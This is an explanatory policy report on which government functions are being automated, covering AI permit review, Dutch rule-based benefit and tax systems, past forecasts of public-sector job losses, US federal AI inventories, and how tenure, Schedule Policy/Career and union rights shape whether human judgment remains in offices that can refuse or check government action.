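# Which Government Functions Are Likely to Be Automated First, and Which Stay Human

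## What does it mean to automate a government function?

Governments carry out their laws through a great deal of routine work. Officials pay pensions, assess taxes, license businesses, inspect buildings and charge suspects with crimes. Automating part of this work means having software do what an official used to do. Governments have done this since the 1960s, mostly with programs that follow rules people wrote in advance. The AI of the 2020s instead learns patterns from large collections of text and images. It can partly interpret a letter or an architect's drawing, where older programs needed a form with fixed boxes, so governments can now automate more kinds of work. Which kinds they automate first depends on more than what the software can do, and "automating a function" can mean several quite different things.

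A function is a recurring job that government must get done, such as issuing building permits. A post is one person's position, and a task is one piece of work within a post. In Denver, the permitting function runs through seven city agencies, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026). A permit review technician in one of those agencies holds a post, and checking that an application includes every required document is a task. Software takes over tasks, and the people who run and fund the office then decide what happens to the post and the function.

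Exposure is the estimated share of a task or post that current AI could perform. Adoption is the actual use of AI in a working office. Displacement is the loss of human posts because AI does the work, whether through dismissals or unfilled vacancies. The difference is easy to see in building permits, because several American cities have been looking at the same product, CivCheck, which reads a permit application and lists what is missing or violates the building code.

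The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) describes a test that measured something close to exposure. The vendor ran real applications through its CivCheck software, and the city compared the results with its own staff's reviews of the same applications. The software was 87% accurate at checking whether an application was complete and 92% accurate at checking whether the design complied with the code. But Seattle had not adopted the tool as of June 2026, when it was still looking for the money and logistical support to go further. Honolulu has adopted it, and Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (Stateline, August 2026) names Honolulu as one of the first cities to bring AI into its permit process.

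An agency can cut staff and buy automation software at about the same time without the software displacing anyone. Denver's planning department went from 310 budgeted positions in 2025 to 251 in 2026, and in March 2026 the city council approved a $4.6 million contract for CivCheck, an AI permit review tool. The layoffs followed a $250 million budget deficit, and officials did not expect the software to go live until the autumn. Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026) reports that one council member, Sarah Parady, did link the contract to the cuts, saying the money could have gone towards staff. It would be displacement if Denver later left technician posts empty because CivCheck handled intake.

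### The four steps of an official act

An official act, such as granting a permit, has four steps. Preparation is gathering information and drafting documents, recommendation is proposing what to do, decision is making the choice, and signature is the formal act for which someone is accountable. One person may do all four in a small town hall, while different people do them in a large city. Software can take over some of the steps and leave the rest to people.

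Suppose someone in Seattle wants to build a cottage in the backyard. City staff first screen the application for completeness. Several teams then check the design against the land-use and building codes, and each either approves it or sends it back with corrections. Every round adds a month or more. Once every team approves, the applicant pays the fees and the city issues the permit.

Using software at the preparation step changes none of this in law. In the arrangement Seattle tested, applicants run their plans through CivCheck before filing, fix what it flags, and then go through the normal review. The city gets better paperwork. Denver accepts only about 37% of applications in the first round and hopes to reach 80%. In Honolulu, the average number of review rounds for one- and two-family houses fell from 3.4 to 1.4, although the city itself reported that figure and was also replacing the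 rest of its permit system.

Seattle recommended piloting only the completeness checks, even though the compliance checks had been more accurate, because its codes contain thousands of requirements, some of them conceptually difficult. An application skips a round of review only if the software catches every fault that staff would have caught. A tool that finds nine faults out of ten may save the applicant no time, since the tenth still sends the file back. The same caution applies to any estimate of exposure, because software can score highly on the checks it can run even if those checks are a small part of the job.

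The same program makes a recommendation if a city reviewer uses it and opens each file with the software's verdict already attached. The city saves very little if the reviewer repeats the whole check, but if the reviewer trusts the verdict, the recommendation has more or less become the decision. Denver's permitting official Robert Peek told council members that similar tools elsewhere had matched reviewers' expectations 99% of the time and cut reviewers' time by up to 70%. A reviewer who has agreed with the software 99 times has little reason to look hard at the hundredth file. Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of the company that owns CivCheck, told Sequeira that the tool only checks facts and that catching its mistakes is the planner's job. The planner is then still responsible for mistakes but does much less of the reading that would reveal them.

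When the decision step in permitting is automated, no reviewer reads the plans, as already happens with rooftop solar panels. NREL's *Automated permitting with SolarAPP+ grew in 2023* describes an online platform from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government research centre. The platform issues a permit instantly if a home system passes an automated check against the code. It also prints a checklist for the inspection after installation. The whole process, from plan review to inspection, is around 14.5 business days faster than the traditional route.

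Permits for solar panels have been automated before those for apartment blocks partly because the judgment had already been removed from solar permits. SolarAPP+ applies national model codes, as NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis* explains, and a home solar system either meets them or it doesn't. Similarly, San José has an AI platform designed to approve backyard cottages, which make up about 40% of the city's permit applications. One person the journalist John Lorinc interviewed pointed out that the state had earlier removed the local discretion that applicants used to spend two years fighting over. Cities are more careful where officials still have discretion. Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who runs Honolulu's permitting department, says AI may not be able to decide less clear-cut cases, where a project meets the requirements on paper but the site is unusual or the neighbours will be affected.

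The remaining part is the signature, which identifies someone whom others can question, sue or dismiss. A solar permit that a platform issues in seconds still carries the local government's authority, even if no official has looked at that particular roof. If something goes wrong, the people who can answer for it are those who chose the platform and those who inspected the finished work. Requiring a human signature on every permit may avoid this problem, but if the signer has not read the file, the signature identifies a person to blame without adding much of a check.

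### From the counter to the system

Governments began using software to make decisions decades before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, by the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002), is the standard account. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens in person and has substantial discretion over what they get.

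Dutch officials once relied on their own judgement to award student grants. They knew many of the students, estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes gave girls less than boys on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. In the mid-1960s the department brought in computers, at first only to store records and print decisions. But automating each step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officials with less to decide. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still handle cases, but through a screen and within limits that the software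 sets.

In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, and a new agency replaced the grants officers with clerks who typed in forms. The computer decided each case, and a person looked at it only if the student objected. By the late 1990s students were entering their own data, and the clerks were disappearing too. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles individual cases from start to finish and the staff design the system, manage it, run the help desk or deal with complaints.

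Until 1990, a Dutch speeding case could pass through three officials. A police officer could settle for a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge imposed the penalty if the driver still refused to pay. In 1990 the Netherlands moved such offences from criminal to administrative law and built an information system to handle them. Cameras came to record most speeding, police clerks entered the data, and a central agency's computers sent out fines with no further human involvement. Drivers could still appeal to the prosecutor, but few did. Under the new law, the prosecutor could no longer reduce a fine when a driver showed convincingly that a road sign was missing.

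By the 2010s, automated systems were doing most of the work in some very large government functions. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) report in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The programs applied formulas to data, and very little of this was AI in any modern sense. Officials decided only the cases that the software had flagged as possible fraud or could not process, for instance because a child had been born abroad. The software therefore determined which cases officials saw.

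Bovens and Zouridis also set out what makes a function easy to automate in this way. Programmers can turn a law into a decision tree if it has an if/then form, but automation is harder if the law merely lists interests for an official to weigh. It is easier when the organisation is centralised and handles many similar cases. It also requires a coalition of lawyers, system designers and cost-minded managers who want the change. Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision factories", agencies that handle thousands of individual cases under a legal framework, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow.

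The effect on discretion is less clear. Bovens and Zouridis argue that it moves to the people who design the software, because someone has to decide what a vague word in the statute means before a program can apply it. Zouridis and colleagues add that formal authority stays with ministers and senior managers. They also cite Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), who found that front-line staff kept some discretion but that it became harder to see. In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2023) used data on 549 Dutch inspectors and found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had, though this reduction did not explain the changes in how they enforced the rules.

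Partial automation may be the worst of the three stages. In a study by Groothuis and Svensson, cited by Bovens and Zouridis, most errors occurred where software gave officials incomplete support, because the officials relied on it too heavily. If that holds for newer tools, keeping an official involved is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

### Offices that can refuse

The officials in the student-grants office could refuse a student, but a few officials can stop or expose an action of the government itself by withholding consent or reporting against it. This report calls their positions refusal offices.

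There are four main kinds. Payment certifiers attest that a payment is correct and lawful before the money goes out. In the US federal government, these certifying officers may be personally liable if it is not. Auditors examine how public bodies have spent money or run programmes, and report their findings to people outside the chain of command. Government lawyers advise whether a planned action is lawful, and can decline to approve it. Prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges, and can turn down a case that the police or a minister wants prosecuted.

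An office like this can lose its force in three ways. In removal, the government abolishes the posts, as the Dutch did with their grants officers in 1986. In hollowing out, a human still holds the post and signs the decisions, but software makes the substantive judgment, as had happened to those officers a few years earlier. In a bypass, the office keeps its staff and powers, but the government acts by a route that no longer needs its consent. In 1990, ordinary speeding fines stopped going through Dutch prosecutors unless a driver appealed, though the prosecutors kept their jobs and their authority over crime.

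Removal is visible in a staffing table, and a bypass is visible in the law or in a count of how many actions officials still handle. Hollowing out changes none of these, so detecting it requires knowing how long officials spend on each file and how often they overrule the machine. All three can happen without a plan to weaken anyone. Bovens and Zouridis describe the Dutch changes as insidious because politicians approved each new rule and each investment in computers without ever openly debating whether they wanted the result.

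Whether refusal offices will be automated early or late, and at which of the four steps, is an open question. The conditions that favoured automation in the Netherlands are present to different degrees in different offices. Certifying payments, much like handling student grants, involves huge numbers of similar files under fairly detailed rules, whereas an opinion on whether the government may lawfully do something it has never done before shares almost none of those features. Those conditions mostly concern feasibility and cost, but refusal offices are also unusual in that people in power may have their own reasons to want them weaker. A government might therefore automate such an office sooner than its workload would justify. It might also leave the office alone, because a human signature is useful to a minister who would otherwise have to take the blame.

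## What have governments automated so far, and how did earlier forecasts do?

Some forecasts of automation in government are now about ten years old, which is long enough to compare them with what happened to staff numbers. Three of the best known, one American and two British, rest on the same 2013 study, in which the Oxford academics Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. The later forecasters looked up government jobs on that list and counted the people who held them. The three forecasts are therefore not really independent, and any flaw in the Oxford probabilities affects all of them.

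### The American forecast

The American estimate appeared in *More Than Meets AI* (2019), by the Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center for The Business of Government. The report matched federal job titles to the Oxford list and kept only direct matches with an automation probability of at least 0.9. That left more than 80 occupations, which employed over 130,000 people in fiscal 2017, including more than a third of the Treasury's staff. Max Stier, the Partnership's president, listed some of the larger groups in *AI will chip away at 130,000 federal jobs in the next decade*: 20,000 tax examiners and agents, 13,000 accountants, 12,000 auditors and 5,600 paralegals.

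It is hard to say whether this forecast has failed, because it described the jobs only as likely to be affected, not as likely to disappear. It also gave no date, and it came with a warning that nobody could know what share of the occupations AI would change. Stier went further, writing that AI would probably eliminate work, and in some cases entire jobs, over the coming decade, which means by around 2029. But even his prediction would count as correct if a tax examiner only spent less time typing.

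The federal workforce has since shrunk by far more than 130,000. UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*, which summarises a Fortune article, reports a reduction of more than 258,000 positions since January 2025. *The Data Briefing* (2017), a column on a US government website, had reported a Washington think tank's estimate that AI could shrink the workforce by 288,000 and save $23.9 billion in personnel costs. The two totals are close, but that does not show that AI caused the reduction.

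But the cuts followed a political decision. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) dismissed more than 24,000 probationary employees at 18 agencies in its first two months. Probationary employees are mostly recent hires, who are easier to dismiss than other staff whether or not their work can be automated. Some of them may have been the people meant to build the software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the government posted at least a quarter of its AI-specific job listings from 2024 onwards, so many of the people it hired could still have been on probation.

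According to Brookings, the administration explicitly linked AI to its workforce cuts. Posts that an agency cut for other reasons could also later stay empty because software does the work, as in Denver's planning department. Headcounts don't record how often this has happened.

A more useful precedent in *More Than Meets AI* is the decline in clerical workers, from 19% of full-time federal employees in 1985 to 4.3% in 2017. Desktop computers and other technology took over many of their tasks, while the government hired people to run new programmes at agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. Office automation reduced clerical work in government, but this took about three decades, and much of the effect was to change which jobs the government hired for.

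### The British forecasts

*The State of the State 2016-17* (2016), by the consulting firm Deloitte and the London think tank Reform, predicted that automation could remove 861,000 UK public-sector jobs by 2030, about 16% of the workforce, and save £17 billion a year in wages. The report classified about a quarter of public-sector jobs as administrative or operative, such as those of clerks and hospital porters, and predicted that automation would mainly replace these. About half of workers dealt directly with the public, as teachers and police officers do, and around a fifth had jobs that required complex judgement.

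One of its charts showed that administrative jobs in local government fell from 99,000 in 2001 to 87,000 in 2015. Public Finance's *Masses of public sector jobs ‘could be lost to automation’* (2016) gave the projection for 2030 as around 4,000. That would be a loss of about 83,000 jobs in 15 years, compared with 12,000 in the previous 14.

A few months later, Hitchcock, Laycock and Sundorph (2017) made a narrower forecast for Reform in *Work in progress*. Frey and Osborne had given many routine administrative roles a 96% chance of automation, and Hitchcock and colleagues applied such scores to current staff numbers. They concluded that technology could replace 248,860 administrative posts across central government, the National Health Service and the police. Central government would lose 131,962 of these over 10 to 15 years. Another 24,000 came from doctors' surgeries, a figure based on the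 ratio of clinicians to receptionists at one pioneering provider.

The central-government part of the forecast is the easiest to check, and so far staffing has moved in the opposite direction. The Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* puts the civil service at 384,230 full-time equivalent staff in June 2016 and 523,185 in June 2026. That is a gain of about 139,000, whereas the forecast was a loss of about 132,000. The forecast period ends sometime between 2027 and 2032, but reaching the predicted size would now mean cutting roughly half of the staff.

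Brexit and the pandemic, which the automation estimates did not cover, account for part of the growth. The number of policy specialists more than doubled. The largest increase in headcount, 63,350 people, was in operational delivery, which includes both benefits officials and prison staff. The Deloitte and Reform report spends several pages on the extra work Brexit would create, including possible new agencies, but oddly then presents its job losses as a separate saving.

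Software may still have saved work, since departments might have hired even more people without it. But the forecasters predicted the number of posts, which depends on how much governments decide to do as well as on how efficiently they do it.

Earlier forecasts may have been right about which jobs were vulnerable. According to *Civil Service Statistics* (2025), the UK government's annual bulletin, the most junior grades fell from 39.9% of civil servants in 2015 to 25.0% in 2025. The whole service was growing, so the number of junior posts fell much less, from about 150,000 in the mid-2010s to a little under 130,000 in 2025, by a rough calculation from the full-time equivalent totals.

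Software that handles forms and routine enquiries would produce this pattern, but so would grade inflation (giving much the same work a higher grade). Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026) names continuing grade inflation as a big reason for the latest rise in median pay. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Recent staff reductions in Britain's civil service have mostly come from departments deciding to shrink. The Cabinet Office went from 6,190 staff to 5,390 in the last quarter of 2025, after offering voluntary exit schemes (Markson, 2026, *Cabinet Office headcount drops by 13% in one quarter*). The civil service as a whole kept growing, and by March 2026 it was larger than at any time since 2005.

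Canada's federal workforce shrank because of a budget cut, but the losses could easily be mistaken for the effects of automation. Morrison (2026), in *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years*, reports that federal employment fell by 6.5% to 344,970. The agencies that lost the most people handle tax, benefits and immigration, which all involve a lot of routine paperwork that software could plausibly take over. National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment, an intelligence agency, were among those that grew.

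But the government had already committed to cutting the public service by 10% by 2028–29. Its early retirement programme drew about 10,000 applications. The largest group of departures was 9,809 fixed-term employees, whose contracts a government can let expire. AI may have made some of these people easier to do without, but the pattern would look much the same if ministers had protected defence and security and taken the savings from the large service agencies.

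### What governments use AI for now

US federal agencies have to list their AI systems in public inventories, which creates an unusually detailed record of the government's AI adoption. Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI use cases at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69% in a year and five times the number in 2023. Large agencies reported 76% of them.

These numbers are imperfect because agencies report their own systems, some offices are unsure what to include, and the lists omit anything deployed through DOGE. Clearer reporting rules also account for some of the growth. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026), a trade-press article promoting a conference, says that use cases more than doubled in 2025, which does not fit the totals Brookings used. The lists also count use cases without regard to scale, so a tool for ten analysts can count as much as one that answers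 calls from veterans nationwide.

Nearly 60% of the inventory entries that give a stage of development are pilots or systems that agencies have not yet deployed, so an entry does not mean that people have stopped doing the work. Many of the systems streamline internal operations, while others support policing, medical care or benefits. About half of the Social Security Administration's use cases (17) support service delivery and benefits processing.

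Most of the deployments that agencies and vendors describe in any detail are at the preparation step. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to collect patients' information at its virtual contact centre. It has since awarded the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion. Salesforce says its agents will route cases, verify benefits and give staff information during live calls. Unlike looking up a rule for the person on the phone, verifying someone's benefits comes close to a decision if nobody checks the result.

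The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses Salesforce agents to process requests at its Office of Chief Counsel, its appeals office and the Taxpayer Advocate, which helps people who have problems with the agency. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, said the agents would not pay out money or make final decisions, but they could still recommend decisions. An official who receives a summary and a suggested answer from the same program could end up deciding in name only, like the Dutch grants officers.

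The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, seems to have gone further in letting software work alone. Its chief information officer says nearly 200 AI agents are already running autonomously (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). But an agent can run autonomously without having authority over anything important. For example, it might reconcile stock records overnight, which is preparation, without being able to place an order, which is a decision. Each agent may also do a small part of many people's jobs, so 200 agents do not correspond to 200 posts.

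The best available guide to the later steps is the "high-impact" category in the US inventories, which covers systems that agencies use as the principal basis for an outcome. Agencies put 445 use cases in this category in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. An official may still make the final choice in these cases, and some of the systems may not have been deployed yet, so the figure is not a count of automated decisions. It does suggest that AI could substantially influence the outcome in a few hundred use cases, while agencies say it plays a smaller part in more than 3,000 others.

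The criteria for flagging systems have also changed. In 2024 the Biden administration used a broader test, asking agencies to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. When the Trump administration replaced that test, agencies removed the flag from 32 systems that Brookings could match across the two years, including tools that sort incoming threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies argued that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

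That may be correct in a narrow sense, since an agent still decides what to do about a threat. But a tool that ranks a report near the bottom affects the outcome even if a person makes every later choice.

The clearest examples of automated government decisions still come from older rule-based systems, such as those for Dutch tax returns, child benefit and speeding fines, and American solar permits. Newer AI can read a letter or answer a telephone enquiry, but in tax and benefits it mostly handles tasks other than the decision itself. Agencies find it easier to trust a formula than a language model with a final decision, even though the language model can do many more of the tasks.

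### Have the promised savings appeared?

Reform's main example of automation was HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax department. Hitchcock and colleagues reported that it had cut its administrative staff from 96,000 to 60,000 in a decade by expanding online services and using better real-time information. It aimed to cut another 11,000. HMRC still employs fewer people than it did in 2010, so some of the reduction was probably real. But the whole civil service shrank by 19% between 2010 and 2016, when the government was cutting spending, so it is difficult to attribute all of HMRC's reduction to automation.

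The further decline did not last either. By June 2026 HMRC had more than 70,000 staff, according to the Institute for Government, and it had added 4,165 in the previous 12 months, more than any other department. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same people. Still, if the online services had permanently removed the need for tens of thousands of officials, the department would probably not be recruiting so heavily.

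In the US, people outside the agencies have questioned whether the newer tools save time at all. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said that some of the technologies the VA had pushed on its employees, including AI, produced incorrect information and even slowed their work. A politician's criticism is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but she was right to focus on whether the tools slow employees down, because the time saved in drafting an answer can be lost in finding its mistakes.

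According to ExecutiveGov, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that earlier workforce cuts had left the IRS with fewer people able to develop and support AI tools, and that the agency had no workforce plan to fix this. An agency that cuts staff before automating their work may lose the people it needs to make the software work.

The inventories do little to help outsiders judge the most consequential systems. Agencies are supposed to report how they tested each high-impact system, how they monitor it, and whether people can appeal. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required risk-management information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact systems. An agency could have done the tests without publishing them, but outsiders then can't tell whether a faster process is also producing more wrong answers.

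In its annual review of the civil service, the Institute for Government welcomed the British government's small initiatives, including AI pilots, but judged them too fragmented and narrow to amount to an established programme of reform. A pilot can work well in one office without allowing the department to cut any jobs. The department saves money on staff only if it changes how it does the rest of its work or stops replacing people who leave.

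### Why old forecasts understate exposure

The forecasters overestimated how quickly posts would disappear, at least in the British civil service, but they probably underestimated how much of the work AI could do. Frey and Osborne scored occupations in 2013, almost a decade before language models that could draft a letter or summarise a file came into wide use. In 2019, the Partnership for Public Service and the IBM Center still described AI as good at moving information from paper to computers, finding answers in large databases and making decisions about simple queries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was using it to read and sort survey responses about workplace injuries.

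By 2026, Food and Drug Administration staff were using AI agents to help with pre-market reviews, which examine a product before a company can sell it. Reviewing a new drug requires scientific judgement, and Deloitte and Reform had said that jobs requiring complex reasoning could not currently be automated, although software could take over some tasks within them. The reviewers still have their jobs, so a forecast that counts only whole occupations would miss this change.

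This problem was extreme in the American forecast, which counted an occupation only if it scored at least 0.9. Doctors score far below that, so the 130,000 did not include them. Yet the VA estimated that its doctors spent two hours on administrative work for every hour with patients. Much of that paperwork is exposed to AI even if the medical work is not, but the forecast treated all of it as safe. Counting every hour of a clerk's job as automatable, by contrast, overstates how much can be automated.

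Newer estimates of exposure can also go out of date quickly. Brookings warns that much more capable systems may overtake an AI pilot before the agency has finished expanding it. An exposure study based on tests of a particular model has the same weakness, since agencies may be buying that model's successor by the time anyone reads the scores. Federal budgeting makes this worse because it begins a year and a half before the fiscal year, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do by the time the money arrives.

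## Do civil-service protections and unions keep functions human?

Job protections probably slow automation, because governments generally find it harder to dismiss staff than private companies do. But they protect the people who hold posts today, so an agency can often move work to software without dismissing anyone, by waiting for those people to leave and not replacing them.

### What the protections cover

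Tenure limits an employer's grounds for dismissing someone. *Opinion and Order* (Furman, 2026), a court ruling on the dismissal of a federal prosecutor, sets out the American rule. Agencies may remove covered employees "only for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and must first give them notice and a chance to respond. Employees who are removed can usually appeal to an agency called the Merit Systems Protection Board.

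When an employer no longer wants a post, redundancy rules typically determine who goes first and how much notice and compensation each person gets. Tenure is much less useful here, because the employer isn't claiming that anyone did a bad job. A tax examiner with twenty years of good appraisals has a strong case against dismissal for poor work, but a weak one if the agency stops employing tax examiners.

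In collective bargaining, a union negotiates a contract for a whole group of employees. It might ask for notice before managers introduce an AI tool, for retraining, or for a promise that no member will lose a job because of the tool. These terms help current members but do little for a clerk the agency would otherwise have hired in five years.

### The slow route in Britain

The British civil service's redundancy principles discourage compulsory dismissals. A department that wants fewer staff can freeze recruitment, move people to other work or pay volunteers to leave, as the Cabinet Office did. Many people also leave unprompted. In 2026, 74% of leavers resigned or retired.

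Ordinary departures can shrink an office quickly without any dismissals for a union to contest. If an office has 100 clerks, 8% leave each year, and the department replaces nobody, about 66 clerks remain after five years.

Hiring has fallen in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins et al., 2026) tracked British civil service job adverts across 949 groups, each a combination of department, profession and grade. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, exposure made little difference to the number of adverts. In the second year, a typical group had about 10% fewer adverts for each standard deviation of extra exposure (roughly the gap between an average group and a fairly exposed one).

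This doesn't show that AI caused the fall, since departments short of money might have cut routine administrative hiring anyway. But we would expect such a fall if managers were letting exposed posts lapse. Managers also have a reason to wait for vacancies because, as Ledingham and colleagues point out, a department saves the full salary when it doesn't refill a post whose tasks are nearly all exposed.

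### The fast route in the United States

The US government has lost people much faster. Talking Points Memo's *House Dems Ready a Plan to Undo DOGE’s Damage* (2026) reports that more than 467,000 federal workers left between the start of President Trump's second term and June 2026. This figure includes people whom agencies replaced, so it is larger than the fall in positions. DOGE dismissed some of them and pressed others into resigning or retiring early. Tenure does little for people who resign, since they usually have no dismissal to appeal.

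Unions have done better against formal layoffs. During the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, seven agencies sent layoff notices to roughly 4,200 employees. A federal judge blocked the layoffs, and the agencies took back those who had already left. Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'* reports that in a September 2026 settlement, the administration agreed to withdraw its guidance authorising layoffs during shutdowns. An agency that wants to permit them again must give the unions 30 days' notice. The unions won, but the 4,200 employees amounted to fewer than one for every hundred who left the government.

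### The Policy/Career schedule

The administration has also removed tenure from some posts. Agencies can dismiss at will anyone in Schedule Policy/Career, a category of career positions that supposedly influence policy. Trump ordered its creation in January 2025. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, published the final rule in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

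An order that Trump signed on 3 June 2026 then moved the first positions into Schedule Policy/Career. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, puts the total at about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions. The administration had estimated 50,000 employees. Bednar, a law professor who opposes the schedule, thinks the administration started with senior staff because moving them is easiest to defend in court, and he expects it to add more employees later.

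The administration argues that managers can't remove bad employees. The White House's order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, claims that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove a serious underperformer. If those figures are right, the old procedures are a real problem. But that is an argument for faster procedures across the government, and it doesn't explain why the list includes so many lawyers and budget officials.

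The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* counts at least 529 legal positions in the order's appendix, along with 342 in budget and finance and 288 in human resources. Several people can hold one listed position, so the number of employees may be higher.

The order covers government lawyers more clearly than it covers the other refusal offices. The legal positions include 245 supervisory attorney advisors and some agencies' general counsels, their chief lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Can Fire More Positions at Will With Trump Executive Order* (2026) reports that the list also includes attorney advisors in the tax agency's chief counsel office. Most federal lawyers still keep their tenure. The Justice Department alone employs more than 10,000 attorneys, more than the total number of people the order moved across the whole government.

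The budget and finance positions involve work similar to that of payment certifiers. They include 32 budget officers and six chief financial officers, who are responsible for spending money as Congress directed. But a budget officer isn't necessarily a certifying officer, so it is unclear how many certifiers have lost protection. The order doesn't cover the auditors at the Government Accountability Office, because they work for Congress.

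For prosecutors, the administration has made the broader claim that Article II of the Constitution lets the president dismiss them whatever the civil service laws require. In July 2025 the Justice Department used this argument to dismiss Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years, without notice or a stated reason. On 26 October 2026 Furman ruled the dismissal unlawful, reinstated her retroactively and awarded back pay up to the date she took another job (CBS News, *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*).

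The ruling still allows the Justice Department to dismiss prosecutors if it follows the legal procedures, and the department plans to appeal, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Rules Trump DOJ Unlawfully Fired Maurene Comey*. Courts are considering the same question for immigration judges, who decide deportation cases and also work for the department. *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026) reports that one of them can proceed with a lawsuit.

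Several lawsuits also challenge the schedule itself. Unions and advocacy groups argue that many of the listed jobs have little to do with policy, and that the government can't take away someone's tenure without notice and a hearing. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) updated the claims in one case on 24 June to cover the new order. Bednar hopes lower courts will block the schedule but expects the Supreme Court to be more hostile to the challengers.

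These measures don't automate any work directly, but they can affect how much human judgment remains in a refusal office. A permit clerk's tenure mostly protects the clerk's income, whereas a government lawyer's tenure also makes it safer to tell a minister or agency head that a plan is illegal. Suppose an AI tool drafts an opinion that the plan is lawful, and the agency head wants it signed by Friday. A lawyer whom the agency can dismiss at will has more reason to sign without looking hard for flaws, which makes it easier for the office to keep its lawyers but lose their independent judgment.

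Reporting a problem has also become riskier. Reclassified employees could previously take complaints of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an agency outside their own department. According to National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the rule, their complaints now go to the head of their own agency or its general counsel. Since the June order covers some general counsels, the official who hears the complaint may also be someone the agency can dismiss at will.

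### Who can still bargain over AI?

In March 2025 Trump signed an order excluding dozens of agencies and departments from collective bargaining, on the grounds that their work concerned national security. A second order in August added others, including NASA and the National Weather Service. Estimates of how many workers lost union representation range from 445,000 to a million.

The courts have not settled whether this is legal. In September 2025 Judge Paul Friedman ordered the government to honour some unions' contracts while their case continued, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Shields Federal Union Rights as Agencies Cancel Pacts* (2025) reports. The government appealed in December. Friedman later sided with staff at Voice of America, the government-funded broadcaster, according to Courthouse News. But in a case brought by the diplomats' union, an appeals court emphasised that judges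 should be highly deferential to the president on such decisions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Foreign Service Association v. Trump*. Whether a federal employee can bargain may therefore depend on which union sued and which judges heard the case.

Congress could restore the rights by law. In December 2025 the House passed a bill to cancel Trump's March order, but it stalled in the Senate. Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026. National Law Review's *On the Clock?* (2026), which discusses a different labour bill, gives them at least 54 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. An amendment to the annual defence bill may be more likely to pass, but it would restore bargaining only for Defense Department employees.

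After the elections, the unions mainly asked Congress to include a 3.8% pay rise in the spending bill due by 11 December. Democratic lawmakers told Talking Points Memo that their plans included restoring bargaining rights and blocking the Policy/Career schedule. None of these proposals concerned AI, which is understandable because a union that may not be allowed to negotiate at all has more urgent problems.

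Even with full bargaining rights, federal unions would have limited influence over automation. US law leaves managers to decide how many people to employ and how to assign the work, and unions can mostly bargain only over how managers carry out those decisions. Bargaining could still get members retraining or a slower timetable, but it would rarely let a union insist that a person keep doing a particular task.

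Legislators can go further, as in New York, where a law on automated decisions by state agencies restricts replacing public workers with AI. Such a rule is easiest to enforce when an agency dismisses someone and gives the work to a program the next week. It is much harder when a clerk retires and the agency leaves the post empty, since nobody has lost a job and the agency can blame its budget. To keep the function human, a law would have to require a person to perform specific steps, and the agency would need enough people to perform them.

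### When staff cuts come first

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at a conference in Washington in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contract support had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (to have a person check what the AI does). According to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and then report back. He would give them as few privileges as possible and continuously monitor the networks they run on.

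Here the people left first, for reasons that had little to do with AI, and their absence became the argument for letting software work alone. In the usual story, an agency buys software and then needs fewer people. Rojas was one official talking mainly about IT and security, and his remarks don't establish that the department has stopped checking decisions on farm loans or food aid. But any manager whose team has shrunk while its caseload hasn't could use the same reasoning.

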